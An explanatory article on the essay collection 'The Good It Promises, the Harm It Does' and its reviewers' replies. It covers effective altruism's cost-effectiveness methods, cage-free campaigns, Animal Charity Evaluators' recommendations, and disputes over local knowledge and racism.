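# Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen's critique of how effective altruism measures good, and the replies

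## The book and the method it attacks

Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which uses of money or time do the most good. It developed in the 2000s around charity evaluators such as GiveWell, whose researchers compare health and poverty programmes in poor countries and recommend those that achieve the most per dollar. Since 2012, Animal Charity Evaluators has rated and recommended animal charities on similar principles.

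In 2023 Oxford University Press published *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of essays against effective altruism. It has seventeen chapters by activists and scholars, a foreword by the Oxford political theorist Amia Srinivasan, and a coda on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Carol J. Adams, one of the three editors, is a feminist scholar and activist who writes about how different forms of oppression connect. The other two, Alice Crary of the New School for Social Research in New York and Lori Gruen of Wesleyan University, are professors of philosophy. Gruen founded Wesleyan's animal studies programme.

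The project began at a summit on animal law and policy in Miami in February 2020, according to a talk Crary (2020) gave that June, *Letter to a Young Philosopher*. In its subtitle, she advised against becoming an effective altruist. The next year she published an early version of her chapter, *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), in the journal *Radical Philosophy*.

Daniel Weltman, a philosopher at Ashoka University in India who reviewed the book with teachers in mind, counts eleven of its seventeen chapters as work on animal ethics. Seven of those deal only with how effective altruists approach animal charities. The other four start with the movement's animal work and go on to make wider accusations, including racism and harm done in the Global South. The remaining six chapters cover capitalism, higher education, sexual harassment and the choice between reform and revolution.

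Weltman also says the book never discusses the movement's aid to people alive today, so a reader might conclude there was nothing wrong with it. This is slightly overstated, since Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, quotes a contributor who writes on page 218 that the global poor suffer ill health "because of capitalist social relations". Still, no chapter takes bed nets, vaccines or cash transfers as its subject. Richard Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, thinks the omission matters less than it seems, because nearly all the worries about the animal work count equally against the human work, if they count against either. Pettigrew gives to charities that GiveWell recommends and has argued in print against longtermism.

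### The money

If Pettigrew is right, the criticism applies well beyond animal welfare, the small part of the movement that the book examines. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that about 10 per cent of the money that effective-giving organisations moved in 2025 went to animal welfare, about half to global health and about 30 per cent to reducing the risk of global catastrophes. Moore works for Giving What We Can, which promotes this kind of giving, and calls the breakdown rough.

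Two organisations account for around 80 per cent of the total. The larger is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it had moved from one main donor to several, though Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, remains the largest. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024. By Moore's figures, roughly $100 million of that went to animals. Animal Charity Evaluators moved between $5 million and $10 million.

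The other is GiveWell, which reports that it raised $616 million in the twelve months to January 2026 and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries (GiveWell, 2026). It expects its 2026 grants to approach or pass $1 billion. Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which promised $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and then another $3.5 billion for the following two years, as Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

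Nobody has a firm total for the movement's funding. Both organisations' accounts include some of the same dollars, and a commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, an attempt to calculate the total, points out that effective altruist funders can't be cleanly separated from others who support the same charities. The published figures suggest a total between $1 billion and $2 billion for 2025. Pettigrew's figure of $46 billion counts pledges, and most pledged money is spent over many years or not at all.

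More money may come from the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, whose founders and some of whose staff have close ties to effective altruism. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80 per cent of their own equity. No one knows how much of this will reach charities that effective altruists recommend.

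### How the method works

The method that directs this money aims at cost-effectiveness, the good achieved per unit of money spent. For example, suppose a clinic programme costs $140,000 and treats 1,000 people.

1. The evaluator chooses a measure of good. A common one in health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit of benefit equal to one year of life in perfect health. A year at 60 per cent of full health counts as 0.6.
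2. The evaluator estimates the effect. If treatment lifts each patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years, each gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 QALY, and the programme produces 1,000.
3. The evaluator compares this with what would have happened anyway. If the government would have treated 300 of these patients in any case, the programme can take credit for only 700 QALYs.
4. The evaluator divides by cost: $140,000 over 700 QALYs comes to $200 per QALY. Without the third step the programme would have looked better than it was, at $140.

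Real estimates are made the same way, though often in other units. Reid describes a $10 million grant to a United Nations fund that buys contraceptives for poorer countries. GiveWell estimates that the grant will pay for about 920,000 couple-years of protection "that wouldn't otherwise have been provided", or about $11 each. A couple-year of contraception is hard to compare with a malaria net, so GiveWell also states the result as a multiple of a fixed benchmark, which for this grant is roughly 19.

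That multiple determines whether a programme gets money. GiveWell sets its threshold at the level above which it expects to be able to fund every programme. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it explains that the threshold fell this year from 8 times the benchmark to 6 because its researchers expected more funds. They think the change may release about $90 million in grants in 2026. A programme at 7 times the benchmark would have failed before the change and would pass now. Coefficient Giving applies a related idea across its causes, holding that money should move between funds until the next dollar would do as much good in one as in another.

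Measuring good starts with a moral choice, and the arithmetic comes afterwards. One such choice is whether an adult's death is worse than an infant's. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on GiveWell's blog that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse". Olson reports that a former White House official recently cited the remark as an example of an insane belief. But anyone choosing between a programme that saves infants and one that saves adults has to weigh the deaths somehow, even if they weigh them equally. The choice is harder still with animals. In its letter, Coefficient Giving credits its grants with improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, but that count doesn't show how much better each life became.

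The steps so far assume that the evaluator can estimate the effect with some confidence. Where success is a gamble, effective altruists turn to expected value: the value of each possible outcome of an action, multiplied by its probability, added up. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on,

EV(*a*) = P(*o*₁ | *a*) × V(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ | *a*) × V(*o*₂) + …

Here P(*o*₁ | *a*) is the probability of the first outcome if the donor takes action *a*, and V(*o*₁) is how good that outcome would be.

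A donor with $100,000 could fund the clinic and, at $200 per QALY, produce 500 QALYs. The same money might instead fund a campaign for a new health law, with a 5 per cent chance of producing 20,000 QALYs and otherwise none. The campaign's expected value is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 QALYs, twice the clinic's. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected value falls to 400 QALYs, less than the clinic's, and a trial cannot establish which percentage is right.

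Pettigrew lists four inputs that someone must fix before any such comparison can start: the available actions, the possible outcomes, their values and their probabilities. Critics mostly criticize the values and probabilities. He thinks the lists of actions and outcomes deserve as much suspicion, since an action that nobody thought of never gets a score, and people who share an outlook tend to think of the same things. He also doubts that a body of evidence always fixes one exact probability for an outcome. If he is right, two careful evaluators could use the same evidence to rank the clinic and the law in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

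### Three charges, two kinds of objection

Three of the book's charges concern this method. Contributors say it favours results that are easy to measure and so neglects political and structural change. They say it sidelines the communities affected, who often know things about their own situation that outside evaluators miss. They also say its numbers reflect the outlook of wealthy donors but are presented as a neutral view of what matters.

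Each of these charges can mean either that the method fails at its own aim of helping most, or that this aim is the wrong one. In the example of the clinic and the law, a critic making the first kind of charge might say that the evaluator put the law's chances at 2 per cent when they were really 5. A critic making the second kind might say that people have a right to the law, whatever the calculation shows.

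The two objections therefore need different replies. When the objection is about which strategies work, effective altruists can accept the correction and move their grants. Chappell, a utilitarian who dislikes nearly everything else in the book, says he expects them to welcome such arguments. Evidence about results can't answer the other objection, because it concerns what people owe to one another, and the two sides could still disagree about that if they agreed on every number.

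According to Brian Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, an effective altruist has to accept only three commitments: that the needs and interests of others give us strong reasons to act, that everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, and that we should decide how to help on the best evidence we can get. Berkey leaves open which measure to use and how to treat efforts to change political or economic institutions, for which good evidence may be impossible to get. On this account, a critic can reject the QALY or want far more money for politics and still be an effective altruist, but not if they think we may direct all our charity to our fellow citizens even when it would clearly do much more good abroad.

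Berkey's definition makes effective altruism hard to criticise, but Crary does not accept that the movement is as free of theory as the definition implies. Her 2021 article sets aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist, that is, must judge actions by their outcomes alone. It criticises the consequentialist thinking that shaped the movement and its institutions. Berkey's own evidence gives her some support. He cites a survey, already several years old when he wrote, in which 56 per cent of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians, another 13 per cent called themselves some other kind of consequentialist, and only 8 per cent chose one of the main rival traditions. The majority's views could therefore shape how the movement makes its grants, even if it is open in principle to everyone.

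Weltman and Chappell both complain that many of the book's contributors do not say which kind of objection they are making. Weltman finds that the chapters on cultured meat and other alternative proteins make a largely empirical case that these products are a poor bet, but leave unclear whether the contributors also object to preferring what works. He finds both kinds of objection in two chapters about individual rescued animals, which sometimes argue that money spent on such animals is more effective than it looks, and sometimes that effectiveness should not decide the matter. Chappell is irritated for a more practical reason, which is that readers who share the goal of promoting welfare could have skipped the passages that reject it if the contributors had marked them.

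The editors' introduction makes both kinds of objection. On page xxv, as Chappell quotes it, they write that the movement supports social structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining its efforts" to do the most good. That objection is that the movement fails by its own standard. A few pages later they object to valuing care for animals only as a means to other ends, which better estimates would not address.

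Some of this blurring is hard to avoid, because "the most good" has no definite content until somebody picks a measure. Pettigrew observes that effective altruists put a lot of work into maximising QALYs and much less into asking people what they want, although he adds that GiveWell long championed GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor families. It seems fair to describe a critic who wants people's own choices to count for more as either repairing the measure or replacing the aim. The chapters on cultured meat, however, could have avoided the blurring with one sentence.

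Weltman thinks the book's objections are important but often poorly argued. He recommends any of the six broader chapters for a course that touches on effective altruism. He writes that many of the other chapters barely engage with the movement's arguments, and that some authors describe its position as if the description were itself a criticism. He finds no mention in the book of several papers that anticipate its objections, including Berkey's. Pettigrew is kinder but similarly complains that the editors let each author cover a personal list of worries, so the same concerns keep recurring, each time only briefly.

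Chappell is the harshest of the three, and his review should be read with some care. It originally cited a sentence by one contributor, Matthew Halteman, as an example of moralising without argument. Halteman replied that the sentence began "One might object", and that the page before it discussed the opposing case. Chappell apologised and deleted the passage from his review.

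## Cage-free campaigns: does measuring results neglect political change?

On most industrial egg farms, hens live in wire cages too small for them to spread their wings. A cage-free campaign asks a supermarket, hotel chain or food manufacturer to promise to buy eggs only from uncaged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, campaigners pressure it publicly. Once it has promised, they check that it keeps its promise. The hens usually live in crowded indoor barns instead and still go to slaughter. This is welfare reform, which improves the conditions of farmed animals without ending animal farming.

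Crary's main evidence that effective altruists neglect politics is that Animal Charity Evaluators strongly favoured welfare reform. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, she looked at the nine groups that held the evaluator's top two ratings for 2019. Eight worked on farmed animals, and six of these worked mainly on welfare reform, including The Humane League, an American group known for cage-free campaigns. She placed only two closer to structural change: the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, which promotes plant-based eating in Brazil. Even this classification is disputable, since other contributors to the book attack meat alternatives for benefiting the food industry.

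The list alone can't show that the evaluator was biased, because six out of eight might be the right share if reform was the best use of the money. The evaluator's own explanation supports Crary better. Its website said it was more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reform than in its estimates of the long-term effects of trying to change the whole system. An evaluator who works this way will mark some projects down for being hard to study, even when they do more good. Critics call this tendency measurability bias.

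### Cage-free eggs in India

The book's most concrete case of measurement going wrong comes from a chapter by Farm Forward, an American group that opposes factory farming. Chappell quotes the passage (p. 45) and calls the chapter by far the most constructive in the volume. Factory farms have not yet taken over everywhere in India, so a shopper may find eggs from caged hens, from cage-free hens on factory farms, and from traditionally raised hens that roam freely. The chapter describes a minor difference between the two factory eggs and "a massive gulf separating both of these from the traditionally produced egg". But animal protection groups recommend the cage-free factory egg, and a conscientious city shopper follows their advice.

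This could mislead an evaluator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign persuades 100 households to buy cage-free eggs. Seventy of them used to buy eggs from caged hens, and each of their switches adds 1 point of welfare. The other 30 used to buy traditional eggs, and each of their switches subtracts 5 points. The total is 70 − 150 = −80. An evaluator who counted new cage-free customers would record 100 successes, even though the campaign had left hens worse off overall.

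The quoted passage describes how buyers could go wrong but gives no estimate of how many do. In a country where nearly all eggs already come from cages, the problem would rarely arise. Effective altruists can also fix it with their own methods, by asking what people would have bought otherwise, and Chappell welcomes the criticism for that reason. Crary thinks the fault goes deeper, and she argues for this in three steps.

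### Crary's three critiques

Crary begins with the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism neglects coordinated efforts to change the institutions that cause suffering. The economists and political theorists who developed it argue that evaluators focus on single actions and their immediate results because their tools detect those best, and so overlook combined efforts that might change laws or markets. Crary applies this to farming, arguing that a campaigner who persuades a company to change its cages leaves the company's business, and the politics that protect it, unquestioned. She thinks Animal Charity Evaluators therefore risks strengthening the industry that causes the suffering.

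Effective altruists had already replied to the general objection, Berkey in a 2018 article and the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer in an essay on activism in a volume Gruen edited. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired much of the modern animal movement. According to Crary, all three admit that some programmes relied too heavily on the kind of evidence that randomised trials provide, but say that effective altruism does not require this. They say an evaluator can assess anything that has consequences, including a mass movement, and Sebo and Singer suggest using history and social, political and economic theory to do it.

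Crary accepts much of this, and said in her 2020 talk that it was right to credit such replies "with hitting their mark". But she doubts that more research on social movements would be enough to solve the problem, because the researchers would still be judging a movement by what it causes. She thinks that may be the wrong standard for an attempt to change what a society regards as acceptable.

Her reason is the philosophical critique. Effective altruists, she says, try to judge from no particular standpoint, which utilitarians call "the point of view of the universe". She opposes this with a view she finds in Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who were philosophers at Oxford during and after the Second World War. On this view, values are real features of the world, but only people with the right sensitivity can recognise them. People who try to set aside their own standpoint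 therefore lose the ability to see what matters, and rely instead on whatever moral position they already favour.

Crary agrees that acting well often means trying to make others better off, but she thinks it sometimes means giving people what they are owed, even if that does less for welfare. Effective altruists would say that giving people what they are owed in such cases, though perhaps fair, produces a worse result. Crary denies that the result is worse. In her view, there is no total independent of morality for ranking a just act against a kind one, so evaluators who use such a total to find the charities that do "the most good" are measuring something that doesn't exist.

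Crary's objection differs from a better-known one by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that impartial morality can require people to abandon the commitments that make them who they are. Effective altruists tend to reply to Williams that protecting your own integrity at other people's expense is self-indulgent. That reply doesn't address Crary's objection, which is about what people can know.

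However, her claim depends on a disputed view of knowledge. She points out that philosophers have long argued over whether reason should aim at abstraction, and says it is "by no means obvious" that those who think so have the better arguments. This shows that effective altruists have taken a side, but her conclusion that their assessments lack authority also requires that side to be wrong.

Another problem is that sensitive people disagree. Chappell mocks "developed sensibility" as a way of telling funders to give Crary's friends more money. The joke is unfair, but advocates with long experience of the same animals do reach opposite conclusions. Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University who has worked in animal advocacy since the early 1980s, rejects every welfare reform. In a review in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, he complains that only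 one essay in the book recognises the importance of the choice between reforming animal use and abolishing it. Crary needs a way to decide between him and the reformers, and a call for more sensitivity doesn't provide one.

The composite critique combines the two earlier ones. Crary argues that nobody can describe social life accurately without making value judgements. In her view, trying to change a society means trying to change its norms, and the effects of this work belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics". She thinks evaluators who aim for neutrality can't understand such work, so they keep to simple projects, where their method looks plausible. She concludes that their neglect of social change is "not a fixable methodological flaw". Dan Boscov-Ellen, a philosopher at the Pratt Institute who also reviewed the book for Oxford Public Philosophy, finds this convincing.

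The argument is convincing up to a point. Someone who didn't understand why people object to cages could hardly judge whether a campaign had changed attitudes. But that doesn't make it wrong to ask about causes and effects, and Crary does so herself. She accepts that welfare reforms can reduce the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but warns that they might also help to perpetuate it. She says that only efforts informed by an understanding of the political and economic forces behind factory farms "have a shot at being more than accidentally effective". These are predictions about what different campaigns will cause, so if they are good reasons to drop cage-free work, evidence about its effects matters too.

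### Reform or revolution

Gruen describes the dispute as one between reform and revolution. Pettigrew, who calls her chapter excellent, compares it to Rosa Luxemburg's attack on Eduard Bernstein, a fellow socialist who had abandoned the goal of revolution. The charge is that effective altruists relieve suffering within a social system that keeps producing it, and so help the system last.

In a passage Chappell quotes from page 255, Gruen also criticises a remark by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. MacAskill thought effective altruists were unlikely to focus on correcting an injustice if they could do more good overall by leaving it in place. Gruen takes this to show that they cannot acknowledge injustice as bad. Chappell answers that people can think injustice is bad without thinking that correcting it must always come first. His reply is logically right, but a critic can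 still hold that some injustices shouldn't be traded against other goods at all.

When the argument is about results, the usual defence of reform is that effective altruists are in no position to change the social system. Pettigrew also suspects that many of them don't want to, because they believe every system causes suffering and that this one, with plenty of philanthropy, relieves it best. But he points out that, by their own standards, they don't need to be sure of success, only to think that trying has a higher expected value. Longtermists already reason this way when they fund work that makes a good distant future very slightly more likely. He adds that the distant future, like a revolution, can go terribly wrong.

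Suppose a donor can fund either a cage-free campaign or, for the same cost, a campaign for a law against factory egg farming.

| Campaign | Chance of success | Hens helped if it succeeds | Expected number of hens helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free pledge | 80% | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| New law, hopeful estimate | 0.5% | 10 million | 50,000 |
| New law, cautious estimate | 0.3% | 10 million | 30,000 |

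Under this formula, the law is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 0.4 per cent. This partly supports the critics, because a campaign that will almost certainly fail can still be the better choice, and an evaluator who left it out because nobody could measure it might be making a serious mistake. It also partly supports the defenders, because the formula has no built-in preference for reform, and anyone who favours the law now has to argue that its chance is nearer 0.5 per cent than 0.3. As with the clinic and the health law, no trial could settle that. Pettigrew would like effective altruists to look for other kinds of evidence, such as evidence from communes and other small-scale versions of the societies that radicals want.

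The table also leaves out harm. Crary's worry about reform could be included as a small chance that the cage-free campaign makes factory farming last longer. If that chance were 0.2 per cent, and the result were as bad for 10 million hens as the law would have been good, the campaign's total would fall by 20,000, to 20,000. Even the cautious estimate for the law would then be higher. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether reform entrenches the industry.

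Chappell says the book offers hardly any evidence that it does, apart from the Indian case. On page 187, one contributor says that people ate more animal products during a period when effective altruist funders gave over $144 million to animal causes, and argues that this "demonstrates" their failure. Chappell replies that consumption might have risen faster without the money. He also notes that cage-free campaigns aim to improve hens' lives, not to reduce how many eggs people eat, and that spending on meat alternatives may produce results only later. Francione's argument from history has a similar gap. He observes that people use more animals than ever after about 200 years of animal welfare laws, but populations and incomes have also grown enormously in that time.

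### What the campaigns have achieved

There is better evidence on whether companies keep their promises. The *Humane League Annual Report 2025* states that companies have fulfilled 92 per cent of cage-free pledges with deadlines in 2024 or earlier, and that 46.4 per cent of American laying hens are outside cages. For pledges due in 2025, The Humane League made a looser claim in October of that year, announcing that a majority of global companies had reached their 2025 goals. All of these figures come from the campaigners, who have an interest in good news. State laws against selling eggs from caged hens also account for some of the change in the United States.

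Estimates of what a dollar achieves vary more. In its 2025 review *The Humane League*, Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the group's work to hold companies to their cage-free pledges helps roughly 11 hens per dollar, and called the figure "highly uncertain". It estimated around three for a similar group in Türkiye. The researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated 12 to 160 years of chicken life per dollar. His unit is different because he counted how long the improvement lasts as well as how many birds it reaches.

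Part of the difference comes from a disagreement about politics. Some evaluators assume that companies would have given up cages eventually and that campaigners only made it happen sooner, so they count the years gained. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* rejects this assumption. It treats advocacy as the decisive cause and counts hens without multiplying by years, which makes its estimate lower than others. Evaluators therefore have to take a view on how social change happens, even for the most measurable work in animal advocacy.

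These numbers are evidence against the idea that companies make cage-free pledges for show. The reforms could still make factory farming more secure, since a company could keep every promise and sell more eggs because its customers felt better about buying them. The reforms could also lead to political change. The Humane League plans to use some new donations to help turn companies' policies into lasting legislation. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without campaigns over many years, looking at egg sales and later laws as well as cage use.

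### How Animal Charity Evaluators chooses now

Animal Charity Evaluators considers more than numbers. According to its *Evaluation Criteria*, its 2025 reviews combined a cost-effectiveness estimate with an analysis of each charity's theory of change, the steps by which the charity's work is supposed to help animals. Reviewers rated how convinced they were by those steps, from "not convinced" to "fully convinced", and separately rated their uncertainty. They also checked whether the charity could use more money well and whether it was well run.

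The evaluator acknowledges that many programmes are "not a natural fit" for cost-effectiveness analysis because they aim at slow changes in attitudes, policies or whole systems. It says it often has to stick to what it can measure more easily and leave out "less tangible effects". This comes close to admitting measurability bias in one half of its method. Reviewers can make up for that bias in the other half, but only by using judgement. Giving What We Can, by contrast, has criticised the evaluator for paying too little attention to what the next dollar would achieve.

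Crary's test gives a similar result today. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) lists ten charities, nine of which work on animals that people eat. By a rough count, six of those nine work mainly on welfare reform, compared with six of eight in 2019. The other three try to change what people eat, often through government. One of them, Dansk Vegetarisk Forening in Denmark, earned praise for its "long-term systemic change" and for influencing the equivalent of $65 million in public funding for plant-based food. Lobbying can clearly win a recommendation, probably more easily when its results can be stated as a sum of money.

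Hard-to-measure work still seems to be at a disadvantage, judging by the charities that dropped off the list. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025* (2025) named six recommended charities that were due for another review. Three kept their status: The Humane League, the Shrimp Welfare Project and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animals in the wild. Three lost it: Faunalytics, which does research for advocates; New Roots Institute, which trains young advocates; and Legal Impact for Chickens, which brings lawsuits. All three help animals indirectly, but so does Wild Animal Initiative, so being hard to measure did not by itself rule a charity out.

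Animal Charity Evaluators' decision on Legal Impact for Chickens closely resembles the invented choice between the pledge and the law. A reader commenting on the evaluator's *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations* pointed out that it had estimated that the group prevented 343 suffering-adjusted days per dollar. A suffering-adjusted day is roughly a day of intense pain, adjusted for how likely the species is to be sentient and how much it can feel. The evaluator recommended Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, with an estimate of 10, but not Legal Impact for Chickens.

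Staff replied that the 343 figure depended on hypothetical future victories, and that the lawyers' record was only moderate evidence that they would win them. Staff had also given little weight to the Brazilian figure, but found that group's theory of change more convincing. They were right to be wary of the unit itself, since a researcher who had worked on revising it said in the same discussion that the 2025 version counted the worst pain as 1,000 times as bad as a milder kind, and that the 2026 update changed this to 50 times.

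The staff also said that the recommendations programme is averse to several kinds of uncertainty, including unknown probabilities and a "low probability of very high impact", because a recommendation moves a lot of money, donors expect reliability, and mistakes have larger consequences. This caution is sensible, but it means that Pettigrew's defence of radical change applies better to the expected-value formula than to the people who pick the charities. A campaign with a 0.5 per cent chance of ending factory egg farming would probably not get a recommendation even if everyone agreed on that probability. It would have a better chance with the evaluator's smaller Movement Grants programme, which accepts more uncertainty and awarded 54 grants in 2025, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *2025 year in review* (2026).

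## Vegan outreach in Black US neighbourhoods and in Brazil: who judges what works?

When Animal Charity Evaluators has no estimates, its staff judge for themselves whether a charity's plan will work. Several contributors to the book think the people who live where the charity works can judge this best.

Brenda Sanders, who wrote the first chapter, is a Black activist who promotes veganism in low-income communities of colour in the United States. Truthdig's *Giving Altruism a Bad Name* quotes her describing her workshops, classes, festivals, food tastings and film screenings, which introduce people to "healthier, kinder, more sustainable choices". Someone once told her that a prominent donor would never fund this work because "there's no way to prove how effective it is".

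Sanders thinks she can tell how effective her outreach is. She says no equation can convert festival attendance into a number of animals saved. But organisers who follow people from one class or event to the next can see their own effect better than activists who pass through. According to Weltman, she believes that only someone who knows how activism works in Black communities can judge it properly.

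Simone de Lima makes a similar complaint about Brazil in the second chapter. She says international animal groups set their Brazilian branches' goals at distant headquarters, with little grasp of local history and politics. She was writing during the pandemic, when people were relying on neighbourhood support networks, and she says effective altruists look down on this kind of small, personal work.

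Both chapters use an example that Pettigrew finds illuminating. Many vegan campaigns promote meat substitutes through supermarkets and fast-food chains. Sanders and de Lima say this probably won't change what people eat in low-income communities of colour in the US, or outside the cities in Brazil. The products cost too much, and many of these people live in food deserts, places with very poor access to supermarkets.

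### The charge of racism

Sanders calls the donor "some rich white guy". She writes that refusing to support a Black activist working in Black communities upholds "white supremacist ideas about which communities are worthy of support" and is "racist, plain and simple" (p. 7).

In the third chapter, Christopher Sebastian argues more broadly that "Normative Whiteness is cooked into the ideological foundation" of effective altruism because it aims to make donors' resources as effective as possible (p. 28). Boscov-Ellen's favourable review in Oxford Public Philosophy, *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, quotes him as saying that the movement reduces complex social issues to measures that matter mostly to white people, and that it "entrenches power in the hands of donors". His criticism goes beyond the fact that most effective altruists are white, so recruiting more Black members would not resolve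 it.

Sanders's charge rests on one refusal by an unnamed donor, who may not have been an effective altruist. The donor's stated reason would also rule out cooking classes run by a white group. It would be discriminatory if donors applied it selectively, and they don't always insist on proof. Animal Charity Evaluators, for example, recommends Wild Animal Initiative, whose research helps animals only indirectly. To find out whether race matters, someone would have to compare Black-led and white-led groups whose work is equally hard to measure. Even if donors demanded proof from everyone, the effects could be unequal, because a small neighbourhood group can rarely afford an evaluation. Sanders may mean this kind of racism, which doesn't depend on what the donor believes about Black people.

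Sebastian's claim is harder to test. People of any race might want a donation to do as much as possible, especially if it is meant to help them. His point about power is stronger, since whoever has the money usually chooses how to measure success.

In his review for Oxford Public Philosophy, Francione agrees that effective altruists disfavour people of colour, women and local activists, but says the animal movement did so long before effective altruism arrived. Animal Charity Evaluators has acknowledged that the movement has a reputation for being wealthy and white, and cites figures showing that more than three-quarters of American vegetarians and vegans are white, compared with 63 per cent of the population.

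Francione also complains that most of the essays discuss who gets the money and too few discuss what it is for. Yet he recommends activism much like Sanders's, in which volunteers run a stall at a weekly market, hand out vegan food samples and talk to passers-by. He says this costs so little that volunteers rarely need donors, although doing without donors is easier for people who can afford to work unpaid.

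### How much local knowledge can settle

The editors say that effective altruism is at odds with liberation movements that insist on "starting with the voices of the oppressed" (p. xxvii). These movements engage with those voices sympathetically and critically, and develop their strategies from there. This approach draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a social position, especially an oppressed one, can know things about it that outsiders miss.

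Pettigrew accepts a moderate version of this view, that local people have evidence evaluators need. He thinks some contributors suggest a stronger version, that local people's knowledge is so good that evaluators have less need for the evidence they usually ask for. He finds this implausible because causes in social life are hard to see, even for the people they harm.

Suppose an evaluator expects a supermarket promotion to reach 10,000 households and persuade 5 per cent of them, or 500, to replace some of their meat. A local organiser then explains that 6,000 of those households can't afford the products or can't get to the shop. That leaves 4,000, so the estimate falls to 200. The evaluator needed the organiser's knowledge to correct the number of households reached, but the organiser may have no better idea than the evaluator whether 5 per cent is realistic.

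Sanders's own classes raise the same difficulty. She can see who comes back, but they may be people who were already losing interest in meat, and what they tell her they eat may differ from what they buy. If a class had more applicants than places, she could fill it by lottery and compare what the people who got in bought with what the others bought, to learn what those who got in would have done without the class. Sanders would probably know better than a visiting researcher what to ask and how to get honest answers.

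Weltman complains that Sanders never makes clear how effective she thinks her work is. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sanders rejects the aim of doing the most good or thinks the donor has misjudged how much good she does.

Chappell complains that the book assumes activists know best and offers little to readers who don't already agree, and he is sarcastic about the idea that oppressed communities know best how to promote animal welfare. He has a point, since living with racism doesn't give people special insight into what hens feel, though it can help them understand how their neighbours decide what to eat. That is closer to what Sanders claims to know. She also wants the people in her classes to be healthier, and an evaluator who counted only benefits to animals would miss that.

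Listening can also produce answers that animal advocates don't want. De Lima's chapter describes workers in Brazil's factory farming industry who got frostbite on the job and were denied proper treatment (p. 18). Pettigrew points out that such workers would probably like better conditions but may well not want the farms to disappear. He says animal advocates have always tried to change people's attitudes rather than follow them.

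Local people disagree with one another too, so a funder who resolved to listen to Brazilians would still have to decide which of them was right. De Lima objects to campaigners who count it as a success when big food companies add plant-based products, and who even offer a vegan label to a Unilever product (p. 18). She says these companies are helping to dismantle environmental and animal protection laws through their allies in Congress. Kulturaustausch's *It's time to rethink veganism*, also by a Brazilian, contrasts the promises of global food producers with the damage meat production does in Brazil. But Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, which is also Brazilian, had been certifying vegan products for seven years when Animal Charity Evaluators (2020) judged its work on making such products available "particularly cost effective".

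### Halteman's middle position

Matthew Halteman, who wrote the sixth chapter, wants effective altruists to fund more kinds of work without giving up their method. He worries that the causes they prefer may not always do more good, and that doing the most good may make the world less just. He proposes building institutions for vegan advocacy in Black communities, universities and religious communities. On page 77 he presents these as the sort of neglected but promising bets that effective altruists already like.

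In a later discussion, Halteman said that facts and arguments often fail to change what people eat, and can make them more resistant if they feel their identity is threatened. He would rather make veganism familiar first. For example, a donor could pay for a university centre that connects existing courses, student clubs and food programmes. His models include the Afro-Vegan Society, which Sanders founded, and the Good Food Institute, which other contributors attack. He disclosed that a relative works at the institute.

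One reader, using reasoning familiar to effective altruists, replied that extra money for outreach at universities might add little because many students might go vegan anyway. Outreach in Black and religious communities could be harder, the reader argued, but so few donors fund it that each dollar might achieve more.

Chappell misread a sentence in this chapter as Halteman's own verdict. The sentence states an objection: that it is wrong to spend tens of millions of dollars on "tech long shots" while neglecting related injustices that hurt vulnerable communities now. Just before that, Halteman wrote that a reasonable person might put some money into distant risks, and that future disadvantaged communities have interests too.

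Another commenter partly defended Chappell, noting that Halteman goes on to support the objection in his own voice for several paragraphs. Halteman admitted he was "a little confused" about what he was doing in his essay and called it an attempt at "both/and". Chappell seems to have identified Halteman's sympathies correctly but misjudged how sure he was.

### Asking the people affected

Effective altruists have made some efforts to let recipients decide what they need. Pettigrew's example is GiveDirectly, which gives families cash with no conditions, so they can choose a roof over a goat without having to persuade anyone that they need it more.

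GiveWell also paid for a 2019 survey in which the research organisation IDinsight asked nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh saving lives against giving families more money. Respondents valued saving lives more highly than GiveWell had assumed. They also put young children's lives above those of older people, the reverse of Amodei's ranking. GiveWell used the answers when setting the values for its calculations, but gave them less weight than the views of its own donors.

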